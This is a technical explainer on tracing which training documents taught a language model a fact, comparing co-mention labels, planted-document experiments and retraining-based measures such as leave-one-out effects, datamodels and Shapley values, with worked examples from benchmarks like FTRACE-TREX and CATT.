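# Retraining with and without planted documents as causal ground truth for fact attribution

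## Fact tracing and its two kinds of answer key

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents from which a language model learned a fact it can state. A language model learns many facts about the world by learning to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Given the name of a college, for example, it can often supply the country. A developer who wants to correct a false answer, or a publisher who wants credit for a true one, has reason to look for the training text it came from. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*.

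Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), gives the example (Carleton College, country, USA). To test a model's recall of this fact, they prompt it with "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and check whether it continues with "USA" or an accepted variant. One can measure recall as accuracy or as the log-probability of the right answer. They trained their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. It got 32.4% of such prompts right, where guessing would score close to zero.

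That web text consists of 365 million passages, and the task is to find the ones from which the model learned about Carleton College. A proponent of a fact is a training document credited with raising the model's probability of stating that fact. Any search engine can produce a list of plausible proponents, but checking whether the list is right requires an answer key.

In pretraining, a model starts from random numbers and trains on the bulk of its text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting numbers and the order of the documents. Two runs on identical documents with different seeds produce slightly different models, so a difference between two models need not come from their documents.

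Most tracing methods belong to one of two families. Word-overlap search, with BM25 as its standard version, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, counts rare words for more, and never looks at the model. Gradient-based influence scores do look at the model. They take the small parameter change that would improve its prediction of a training document and the change that would improve its answer to the query, and they rank the document highly when the two changes point the same way. In the simplest form the score is a dot product of two gradients:

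score(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document, q is the query, and L is the model's prediction error on each.

### Labels from texts that mention both entities

The easiest answer key to build matches a database of facts to a body of text. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) matched 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts to triples in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and produced about 11 million alignments. The software links each person, place or thing named in a sentence to its Wikidata entry. If a Wikidata triple joins two of them, the sentence is labeled with that triple. This method, known as distant supervision, assumes that a sentence naming both ends of a known fact probably states the fact. Such an answer key consists of co-mention labels, which count a text as a proponent because it mentions both the subject and the object.

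The assumption fails in predictable cases. "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" names both Dublin and Ireland, so it can be matched to the triple that makes Dublin the capital of Ireland, which no reader could learn from that sentence. In another example, two sentences about David Bowie's birth in London to his mother and father yield a triple about his parents' divorce and another about his mother's death in London.

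Elsahar and colleagues tried three versions of the alignment and paid crowd workers to check 2,600 of the results, with at least five judgments on each. Pairing every two entities in a sentence gave 88% correct labels. Requiring the sentence to also contain words for the relation, such as "born in", raised this to 95.7%. Assuming that every sentence in an abstract is about the subject of the article gave the best result, 97.8%. Accuracy was much lower for some relations. In the all-pairs version, only 40% of the "capital" labels and 14% of the "shares border with" labels were correct.

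Even 97.8% is probably too high an accuracy figure for fact tracing. The sample record on the *T-REx* project page, which comes from the most accurate version, attaches the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the Andorra article. That sentence uses the word "Catalan" only to introduce the country's name in Catalan, and the article states the official language several sentences later. The instructions had crowd workers check whether the *document* mentions the triple, so they would mark this label correct, even though it is wrong for someone who wants to know which sentence taught the model the fact.

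### FTRACE-TREX and its novelty filter

Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, on these alignments. They hid either the subject or the object in T-REx sentences to make fill-in-the-gap examples for fine-tuning. The queries came from LAMA, an existing test set that expresses the same triples in template sentences. A T-REx sentence is a proponent of a query if it carries the same triple. The benchmark has 1,560,453 masked training examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 proponents per query. This average overstates the number of distinct texts because different maskings of the same sentence are counted separately.

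So far, the key is based only on co-mention, so it doesn't account for facts the model may have known before fine-tuning. The model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters and was pretrained on text that included all of Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, its top three guesses already included the right answer for 24.3% of the queries, and fine-tuning raised that to 47.42%. When the model already knew the answer, it had little left to learn from the fine-tuning sentences, even if they stated the fact. Akyürek and colleagues therefore evaluated on a novel subset of queries, those where the answer was outside the model's top three before fine-tuning and in first place afterwards.

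This filter is a step towards causation because it compares the model before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning adds the entire collection at once, so the comparison shows only that something among a million and a half examples taught the model the fact. Identifying which examples did so still depends on the co-mention labels. The paper acknowledges two further gaps. A model can partly know a fact already, and if the correct answer was just outside its top three, it may have needed only a little more training. A model can also infer a fact from a related one, such as that Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that puts his birth in Honolulu, and the labels mostly miss such indirect proponents. A companion dataset of invented facts about made-up entities avoids both problems.

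Two scores compare a ranked list with the key. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, depends on how far down the list the first true proponent sits:

MRR = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1/rank(q)

The sum runs over the queries q in the set Q, and rank(q) is the position of the first true proponent. If three queries have their first proponents at positions 1, 2 and 5, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.57. Recall@k is the share of a query's proponents that appear in the top k. A fact with four proponents, three of them in the top ten, has a recall@10 of 0.75. Chang and colleagues instead count a fact as a full success if at least one proponent is in the top ten, so the same list would score 1. Both versions of recall@k describe a search result, not the model's recall of a fact.

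On the novel queries, BM25 had an MRR of 77.55 out of 100, compared with 67.66 for the best method with access to the model. TracIn, a gradient-based method, scored 62.38 with checkpoints from pretraining but only 48.56 with checkpoints from the fine-tuning run in which the model learned these facts. One might expect the reverse if the key marked the texts that taught the model the facts. The paper suggests that gradients may shrink once a model has mastered an example. Another possibility is that methods score well against the key for finding similar wording as much as for finding influential texts.

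A method's score also depends on how many candidates it has to search. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues ranked only the true proponents plus up to 300 other candidates per query. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) ran a newer gradient-based method on the same benchmark. When Chang and colleagues reimplemented that method, it had an MRR of 0.401 in the small pool and 0.001 against all 19.6 million T-REx sentences.

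The task began with FTRACE-TREX, but researchers have since become more suspicious of its labels. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued that such benchmarks favour word overlap. They replaced entities in the supporting texts with related wrong ones (Google for Microsoft, for instance) and retested. On a one-billion-parameter model, the gradient-based methods then had a recall@50 between 0.465 and 0.500, compared with 0.305 for BM25. On an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the plain gradient dot product still did worse than BM25. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that existing benchmarks contradict one another about BM25 and differ in too many ways to tell why. BM25 does well again in their own benchmark, which fine-tunes a model on fictitious facts.

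### The causal answer key

Part of the trouble is that "which text does this fact come from?" can mean two different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Corroborative attribution means finding texts that support a statement, and the same texts would support it whichever model produced it. Contributive attribution means finding texts that made a particular model produce the statement, compared with a model trained without them. Worledge and colleagues describe FTRACE-TREX as a mixture, in which researchers use contributive methods to look for corroborative texts.

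A text can state a fact without having caused the model to know it, and a text can help cause the knowledge without stating the fact. A causal answer key therefore has to come from training. Let D be the full training set, S the documents under test, and f the model's recall of a fact. The effect of S is a difference between two trained models:

effect(S) = E[ f(model trained on D) ] − E[ f(model trained on D without S) ]

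E is the average over random seeds. If the effect is clearly positive, S helped the model learn the fact. The definition does not refer to the topic of the documents in S.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity with the opposite sign, as the model without the document minus the model with it. They also warn that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are separate interventions, and an estimate for one does not carry over to the others. The choice of f also matters. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the model's error on the answer from a change in what the answer means. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", its error on the original wording may be quite different, but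 the claim is the same. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed.

Chang and colleagues give examples of influential texts that do not state the fact. For the prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), their gradient-based method ranked a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, highest. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a fair guess.

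They also ran a rough causal check, which they call a tail-patch, by taking one extra training step on a single text, starting from the finished model. Sentences that T-REx lists as stating the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average, and the texts that their own method picked raised it by 0.90%. This is suggestive, but the test somewhat favours texts chosen by their gradients, because a training step follows a gradient. Retraining gave a similar result on FTRACE-TREX, where Park and colleagues found that removing the labelled proponents hurt the model less than removing the texts TRAK had picked.

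Co-mention labels and text matching remain in use because they take little compute. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) match a model's output word for word against 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about four and a half seconds, but they caution users against reading the matches as causes. The causal key requires a new model for every set of documents tested, and Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of this evaluation take hundreds of retrained models. For real facts, it is also hard to decide what belongs in S. The subject and object of a common fact can appear together in more than 10,000 passages of the web text that Chang and colleagues used, and a list of those passages would still leave out the other Alemayehu.

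## What planting a document establishes

If experimenters invent a fact, they also write every document that states it, so they know exactly which documents belong in S. In what Akyürek and colleagues call "novel fact injection", experimenters find facts that a model does not know, turn them into training examples, and fine-tune the model until it can state them.

1. The model did not know the fact before it trained on the planted documents.
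2. Nothing else in its training data states or implies the fact.
3. After training, the model recalls the fact.
4. Therefore the planted documents, taken together, caused the recall.

The conclusion is that a second model, trained on everything except the planted documents, would fail the question. Premises 1 and 2 imply this without anyone having to train that model. An answer key that rests on this argument consists of labels by construction, in which a document is a proponent because the experimenters wrote the fact into it. These labels are only as reliable as the premises. To measure the effect, the experimenters have to train the second model too (the control run) and compare its recall with that of the treated run. Papers call both labels by construction and measured effects "ground truth", but the two support quite different claims.

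### Prior knowledge

Knowing a fact is a matter of degree. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that produces a statement with 10% probability should count as knowing it. Any cut-off gives odd results near it. With a cut-off of 10%, a model that goes from 9% to 11% counts as having learned the fact, but one that goes from 11% to 95% does not, because it already counted as knowing it.

A before-and-after test can also count a fact as newly learned when the model has only learned the answer format. The mT5 model behind FTRACE-TREX may have stored some facts in pretraining that it could not yet produce in a fill-in-the-gap template. Fine-tuning on sentences with gaps would teach it the template, whether or not any of them stated the fact in question. Such a fact would pass the novelty filter, and the sentences that state it would be credited with teaching it. In that case premise 1 is,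 strictly speaking, false, but the test for it would not detect this.

Invented facts avoid both problems because the model cannot have even partly learned them beforehand. FTRACE-SYNTH, the companion dataset that Akyürek and colleagues built for this purpose, has 5,000 made-up entities with numbered names such as "entity-4" (also written "IV-entity"). It links them at random through 37 relations from T-REx to produce 50,000 training facts such as "entity-3300 was written in entity-997". The model answered none of the test questions before fine-tuning and 81% of them afterwards.

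A control run is another way to account for prior knowledge. Whatever the model learned from other documents is present in both runs, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. If the experimenters measure recall as a log-probability, they also don't need a threshold. The measured effect is then correctly smaller for a half-known fact, because the model had less to learn from the planted documents.

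### Inference and lucky guesses

Premise 2 fails when a model can infer the fact from a related one, as in the Obama example. FTRACE-SYNTH links its entities at random, so none of its facts makes another more likely. The drawback is that its text doesn't resemble anything in a real training set.

When invented facts are more natural, a model can infer some of them without training on them. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had three language models write short Wikipedia-style articles on fictional topics and kept 3,537 of them as a benchmark called FakeWiki. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this text for three passes. To confirm that the topics were fictional, they asked a language model whether each title existed in the real world. This checks only the subject of the article. A model that has never encountered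 an invented Norwegian composer can still guess that he spoke Norwegian. The prompt for the articles asked for plausible details, which a model has some chance of guessing.

The format of a question can also reveal the answer. Yu and colleagues found this in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), for which they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In one of its two tasks, the model learns invented routing rules. One rule sends luggage with a red strap to the "Birch" queue and all other luggage to "Cedar". The test describes a piece of luggage and asks for its queue. The original model gets 50% of such questions right by almost always naming the queue the question mentions first.

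After training on three documents per rule, accuracy was 68.6%. This looks like learning, but much of it is chance. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and flips a coin for the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 · accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 68.6% then corresponds to a k of about 37%. Nearly half of the right answers would be lucky guesses that the planted documents did not cause. This estimate agrees well with a check by Yu and colleagues, who changed one property of an item at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. Changing the deciding property changed the answer more often than changing an irrelevant one did, by 39 percentage points with three documents per rule and by 90 points with fifty. With one document per rule, the difference was only 12 points (at 55% accuracy), and they left that setting out of their main tracing tests.

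In CATT's other task, lucky guesses are very unlikely. Each fact is about an invented function that returns the same value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7. Yu and colleagues added both names to the model's vocabulary as new, randomly initialized tokens, so the original model has no information about either. Premises 1 and 2 are about as certain here as they can be. They are nearly as certain for the corrupted facts that Jiao and colleagues use, with Google in place of Microsoft. Those facts contain real names, but few other texts will contain the same error.

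### Recall after training

Researchers can check premise 3 directly, and it often fails. The fine-tuned model got 19% of the FTRACE-SYNTH questions wrong, so Akyürek and colleagues scored tracing methods only on questions that it had learned to answer. The check also needs wording that the planted documents do not contain, because otherwise it may show only that the model can continue a memorized string. For CATT's function task, Yu and colleagues had a language model write the documents and rejected any that contained the phrase "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100. They tested the model with prompts such as "The output of f7(67) is".

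FakeWiki's scoring doesn't rely on this premise. Li and colleagues record whatever the model answers, and a tracing method succeeds if its top ten includes a document labelled as a source for that question, whether or not the answer is right. This matters because the benchmark also includes an "anti-document" for each article, a lightly edited copy that can no longer be used to answer the questions correctly. Anti-documents are meant to catch methods that match documents by topic alone, and a method gets no credit for returning one. But the models apparently trained on them along with the other variants of each article. The editing instructions allowed changes as well as deletions, so an anti-document may give a wrong date where the article had the right one. A model that answers with the wrong date probably learned it from the anti-document, but a method would still get credit for returning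 the original article.

### What labels by construction leave out

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is about the planted documents as a group. A question in FTRACE-SYNTH has 62 proponents on average. The labels would be the same whether the model had learned the fact after ten of them and the rest changed nothing, or a few of them had most of the effect.

CATT shows this gap more clearly because Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They scored tracing methods by recall@N, the share of a fact's N documents that a method places in its top N. The table gives their results for the function task with 50 facts, averaged over three seeds for the model and the gradient-based methods. EK-FAC is a gradient-based method that corrects for the curvature of the model's loss. A random ranking would score 0.02.

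| Documents per fact (N) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Model's accuracy on the facts | 88.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRAK, recall@N | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC, recall@N | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25, recall@N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in TRAK's score as a failure to cope with redundancy. That is probably right in part, but the number of times the model saw each document also changed. They kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were fifty. Five documents per fact were also already enough for perfect accuracy, and nobody knows how many the model needed when there were fifty. A method that correctly singled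 out five important documents and ranked the other 45 low would have a recall@50 of 0.1.

Some evidence counts against this charitable reading of TRAK. Yu and colleagues found that the plain gradient dot product, which also did badly at first, reached a recall@N of 0.99 at fifty documents per fact after two changes. They averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, and they computed the gradients from each token's log-odds instead of the usual loss. The usual gradient equals the log-odds gradient times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so tokens the model already predicts with high probability add almost nothing to the usual score. The gradients therefore already contained the information needed to find all fifty documents. But the changes work largely by giving more weight to the answer token, which became 5 to 11 times as common among the top-scoring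 positions as in the documents overall. A method that only located the answer in the text would get a perfect score, whether or not each document affected the model.

The labels for irrelevant documents are just as untested. A second version of the function task adds one decoy for every fact document, such as "The output of g7(23) is v7". This decoy is labeled irrelevant to f7 because it is about a different function. With decoys present, the gradient-based methods scored badly against the labels, with TRAK's recall@N at 0.01 or less throughout and EK-FAC's averaging 0.06. BM25's stayed between 0.89 and 1.00. But the decoy uses the exact template of the test question, which the fact documents never do, and it ends in the right answer, so some decoys may well raise the probability of that answer. Finding out would require retraining without them.

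FakeWiki has the opposite problem: it labels some documents as sources that may have taught the model very little. Some of its variants hide the answers to an article's questions inside an article on an unrelated topic. The instructions for these variants suggest using synonyms, mild puns or an acrostic of sentences' first letters, and forbid mentioning the original question. A model would have trouble learning a fact about an invented battle from a pun in an article about architecture, but Li and colleagues count such a document as just as valid a source as a plain paraphrase.

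On these labels, a ranker they trained on 80% of the articles and tested on the rest had an average recall@10 of 52.2%, compared with 37.3% for the strongest existing search method in each setting. This result is useful for finding text that supports an answer, but they describe a high rank as evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim".

### Requirements for a control run

A measured effect replaces premises 1 and 2 with a second training run, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two runs otherwise match. For the control run, it is better to replace the planted documents with other text of the same token length in the same places than to delete them. Deleting them would leave the control run with fewer training steps. Training schedules usually reduce the step size over time, so the model would also train on the remaining documents with different step sizes.

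CATT's comparison of training with and without decoys unintentionally changes two things at once. Both versions have exactly the same fact documents, but adding decoys doubles the total number of documents. Yu and colleagues kept the number of passes the same, so training also doubled, from 1,000 steps to 2,000. With ten documents per fact, accuracy was 100% without decoys and 77.5% with them. The comparison cannot show whether accuracy fell because decoys interfere with learning or because training was longer.

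What the effect means depends on which text replaces the planted articles. If ordinary web text replaces them, the control model lacks the fact, but also the subject's name, the articles' style and any practice with their format. An article about the same invented subject with the answer left out would isolate the fact much better. FakeWiki's anti-documents are nearly suitable, although Li and colleagues did not train a control model with them in place of the originals. An experimenter would have to make the texts equal in length and exclude edits that insert a false answer.

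Every other document should keep its place in the training order. Developers often join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of fixed length, so a substitute that is a few tokens short shifts the contents of every later block. Order can matter a great deal. The three CATT models for each setting differ only in the order of their data, and in the decoy setting with ten documents per fact, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 25 percentage points.

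The original model cannot serve as the control either. When Yu and colleagues retrained on FTRACE-TREX under new seeds with nothing removed, the new models recalled on average only 86% of a set of facts that the first model had got right. Anyone who had removed some documents and compared the retrained model with the first would have wrongly attributed this 14-point drop to the removal. Using the same seeds and training order reduces such differences but does not eliminate them, because every training step after the first substitution starts from slightly different parameters.

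The last requirement is to search for existing copies of the fact, both in the text the two runs share and in the base model's earlier training data. An overlooked copy undermines labels assigned by construction, because a text that is not on the list may have taught the model the fact. It also shrinks a measured effect, because both models have been trained on the copy and so differ less. The measurement is still correct for that training set, but it understates what the planted documents could have done alone.

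A word-for-word search, like the one in OLMoTrace, finds exact copies quickly but misses paraphrases. If the developer keeps the pretraining text secret, outsiders can't search it, and brand-new tokens like those in CATT are the safest way around this. The planted documents also need to be checked against each other, because a language model that writes thousands of fictional articles may well repeat itself. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates for this reason, but two differently worded articles can still share a fact.

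### Natural facts

An experiment that meets all these requirements measures the effect of specific documents on one fact in one training run. It does not show that a document about a real college contributes about as much as a planted one.

Premise 2 holds for an invented fact because the experimenters have made sure the model can't learn it any other way. A model can learn a real fact from many other sources, including other texts that state it, related facts and hints in names. An experiment with random links between numbered entities therefore can't show how much those sources matter, or whether a tracing method would find documents that contribute in those ways. Methods can also rank differently on invented and real facts. On FTRACE-SYNTH, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 100 and BM25 had 87.69, whereas BM25 was ahead on the real facts of FTRACE-TREX. Akyürek and colleagues say this is likely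 because the model already knew many of the real facts and because the real questions share more wording with their proponents. The two datasets differ in both respects, so the reversal doesn't show which matters more.

Planted documents also differ from ordinary pretraining data in how intensively the model trains on them. CATT's function documents are about 140 words long and cover a single fact, and the model trains on each one between 4 and 200 times at the very end of training. A web page in a pretraining set may appear once, early on, and mention the fact in passing. Such concentrated training also changes the rest of the model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives about 11%, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.5% before fine-tuning, 31.5% after the function task with ten documents per fact, and 19.7% after the version with decoys. A model that has lost this much general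 knowledge may also have lost many of the associations that help it learn and recall real facts. FakeWiki's three passes over encyclopedic prose are closer to ordinary pretraining, but no other text describes its subjects.

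## Removing one document, all documents on a fact, or a random half

When four planted documents state the same invented fact, a control run can omit one of them, all four, or a random half of the entire corpus. These comparisons measure different effects, and they can disagree completely even without training noise.

Write r(A) for the expected recall of a model trained on the document collection A, averaged over random seeds. Let D be the full training set, F the documents in D that state the fact, and d one of those documents. Then:

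leave-one-out effect of d = r(D) − r(D without d)

leave-fact-out effect = r(D) − r(D without F)

add-one effect of d = r(D without F, plus d) − r(D without F)

The leave-one-out effect measures whether d was necessary, given the rest of the training data. The leave-fact-out effect measures what all the documents on the fact contributed together. The add-one effect measures whether d is enough by itself in a corpus that otherwise lacks the fact.

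### Four documents, each of them enough

Suppose a model always recalls the fact if it trained on at least one of the four planted documents, and never recalls it otherwise. Removing any one document leaves three others, so all four leave-one-out effects are 0. Removing all four takes recall from 1 to 0, so the leave-fact-out effect is 1. Adding any one document to a training set that has none of the four takes recall from 0 to 1, so each add-one effect is also 1.

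Each of these documents has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even though the model would not have learned the fact if all of them had been removed. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. CATT, with fifty documents per fact, is probably close to this case, since five per fact already gave perfect accuracy. Common real facts, which appear in thousands of passages, are probably closer still.

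Measuring recall as a log-probability reduces the problem slightly. A fourth document might still raise the probability of the answer from 97% to 98%, so its leave-one-out effect would be positive, but an experimenter would need many runs to distinguish an effect that small from zero.

Add-one effects are easy to measure with planted documents but hard to measure for real facts, because researchers must first find and remove every other source. CATT's setting with one document per fact comes close to measuring an add-one effect, but the model trained on each document for 200 passes, so its high accuracy doesn't show that one pass would have been enough.

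### Averages over random subsets

Estimating leave-one-out effects also takes a lot of compute, because each document requires its own set of control runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that, for image classifiers, estimating one effect with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs. For 50,000 training images and a σ of 0.1, that comes to about five million runs.

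Their alternative is to train a pool of models on random subsets of the data and use the whole pool for every example. For any training example d, some of the models will have trained on it and the others won't. The estimate is the difference between the two averages:

subsampled influence of d = average recall of models whose subset contains d − average recall of models whose subset lacks d

The same set of about 1/σ² runs can now be used to estimate the effect of every training example. Feldman and Zhang put 70% of the data in each subset. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the true leave-one-out effect, but would leave too few models trained without a given example. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet.

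They then looked for pairs in which one training image raised the chance of classifying one test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, covering 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100 they also checked the estimates by removing the influential training images and retraining, and accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. So the estimates find training images that affect accuracy, at least when those images are rare.

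The same method applies to text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 language models on each of three collections of about two million documents, with a random quarter of the documents in each subset. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = E[ accuracy on x, if x was in the subset ] − E[ accuracy on x, if it was not ]

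Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The average runs over random subsets and random seeds. The counterfactual influence of x on another text x′ has the same formula, but with accuracy measured on x′, so memorization is the influence of x on itself.

The highest influence reported, 0.378, is between two copies of one Reuters article. The influence was 0.121 between two nearly identical reports about a former pope's memoir, and only 0.036 between two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall. These numbers are based on accuracy over every token, so they mostly reflect shared wording. For fact tracing, x′ should be a short question, and accuracy should be measured only on the answer.

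### How redundancy shrinks the average

To see what a random-subset average does to the four documents, let A be a random collection that contains each document other than d with probability t. The average effect of d is then

g(t) = E[ r(A plus d) − r(A) ]

In the example, d changes recall only if A contains none of the other three documents, which has probability (1 − t)³. With half the data in each subset, each document's average effect is therefore 1/8. It is 0.42 with the quarter that Zhang and colleagues used, and 0.027 with the 70% that Feldman and Zhang used. Both teams drew subsets of a fixed size, but in a large collection this makes almost no difference. With 70% subsets, a 15-point threshold would miss even three interchangeable sources, because each would have an average effect of 9 points.

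Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real text. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, memorization scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. When many template-written articles resembled a test article, they split the influence between them.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate the memorization of rare details from common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France, so a measure that goes to zero for common knowledge suited their purpose. It is less useful for finding out where a model learned about Paris, because a low counterfactual influence could mean that a document taught the model nothing about the fact, or that many other documents taught it the same thing.

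No single subset size suits both facts that many documents support and facts that only a few support. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found a group of near-duplicates of a test photograph using subsets with 10% of the training images, but missed the group using subsets with 50%. They give the example of a plane on a blue sky. If half the training set nearly always contains enough similar planes, the model does well every time and no single photograph seems to matter. Small subsets sometimes lack the entire group, which makes its effect visible. But small subsets are worse for an unusual image that depends on a few examples, because most subsets will lack those examples and the estimate spreads their effect over a larger group.

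### Datamodels

For a given query, Ilyas and colleagues fit a simple function, called a datamodel, that predicts what a model will do from the list of documents it trained on.

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on the subset and record its output on the query.
3. Describe the subset as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each document it contains.
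4. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the row.
5. Read the weight of each document as its contribution to the output.

The fitted function has the form

predicted output(A) = w₀ + Σ w(d), summed over the documents d in A

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used the same classifiers for every test image. They recorded a continuous margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, because a right-or-wrong result would discard information and suit a linear fit badly. Their regression penalizes large weights so that most end up at zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training images.

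If each document enters the subset independently with probability 1/2, a document's ordinary regression weight is its average effect g(1/2). Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result, that with random halves and unlimited models, regression weights and subsampled influences differ only by a constant factor.

Any subset of the four documents that contains d gives a recall of 1. Subsets without d also give a recall of 1 unless the other three documents are missing too, so their average recall is 7/8. Each document's weight is the difference between these two averages, 1/8. Average recall over all subsets is 15/16. The average subset contains two documents, which together contribute 2/8, so the constant w₀ is 15/16 − 2/8 = 11/16.

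| Fact documents in the subset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random subsets | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Actual recall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall predicted by the datamodel | 11/16 | 13/16 | 15/16 | 17/16 | 19/16 |

With all four documents removed, the datamodel predicts a recall of 11/16, but the true recall is 0. It predicts a leave-fact-out effect of 1/2, half the true size. More training runs would not help, because this is already the best linear fit, and it explains only 4/15 of the variance in recall. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to estimate the unexplained variance without fitting the datamodel, so an experimenter can find out beforehand whether a linear fit is worthwhile.

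On photographs, linear datamodels work much better than this example suggests. For new random halves, their predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 retrained classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their likely relevance to a test image, and the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. This figure pools many test images and set sizes, so part of it probably reflects that removing more images does more damage. Still, it is strong evidence that effects can be additive, though they admit that they have little justification for why. One possible reason is that the margin on a photograph depends on many training images that each move it slightly, while recall of a fact may jump once the model has been trained on that fact.

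In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) tested a case with redundant training data. Small language models learned to chain additions, as in 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13, 13 + 3 = 16, with numbers above 30 wrapping round to zero. The training data came in 24 groups. To answer a question, a model needed two particular relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups. After 512 training runs, a linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.687 on new subsets, and doubling the number of runs only reduced this to 0.669. A datamodel that allows for interactions between groups reached 0.071 with the same 1,024 runs. It also halved the error in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach a relation.

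They designed that task to make linear datamodels fail. Redundancy did less harm, though still enough to matter, when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on associations between people, sports and music. The linear datamodel then explained 58% of the variance on new subsets, and the best single interaction model explained 67%.

### Shapley values and facts that need two documents

Leave-one-out effects and random-half averages are points on the same curve, g(t). Heidari and colleagues show that g(1) is the leave-one-out effect and g(1/2) is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. The average of g(t) over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, a game-theoretic way to divide a joint payoff between players. If only the four planted documents vary and the rest of the corpus stays in every run, g(0) is the add-one effect.

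A more intuitive way to compute the Shapley value is to imagine adding the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each with the change in recall when it joins. In the example, whichever document comes first gets all the credit. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. (These orders are only for bookkeeping. The model trains from scratch on each collection.)

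Feldman and Zhang remark that influence measured on random halves is closely related to the Shapley value, because a random subset of a large collection usually contains about half of it. Strictly, that reasoning leads to the Banzhaf value, which differs greatly from the Shapley value when documents are redundant. If any one of ten documents is enough to teach the fact, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a random-half average of 1/512. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, estimate average effects for a range of sampling schemes, including one that gives the Shapley value. If only k of N documents have a large effect, the number of runs they need grows with k · log N. That is encouraging for a planted fact with four documents, but a fact stated on thousands of pages doesn't meet the condition.

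Some facts have the opposite structure. *TRAK* gives the example of a model that learns from one text that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and from another that Giza is in Egypt. The model may then be able to name the country with the largest pyramid, although neither text contains that fact. If it needs both texts, removing either one eliminates recall, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, while each add-one effect is 0 because one text alone is not enough. In a random half, each text has an effect only when the other is present, so its average effect is 1/2. The fitted line predicts a recall of −1/4 with neither text, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both.

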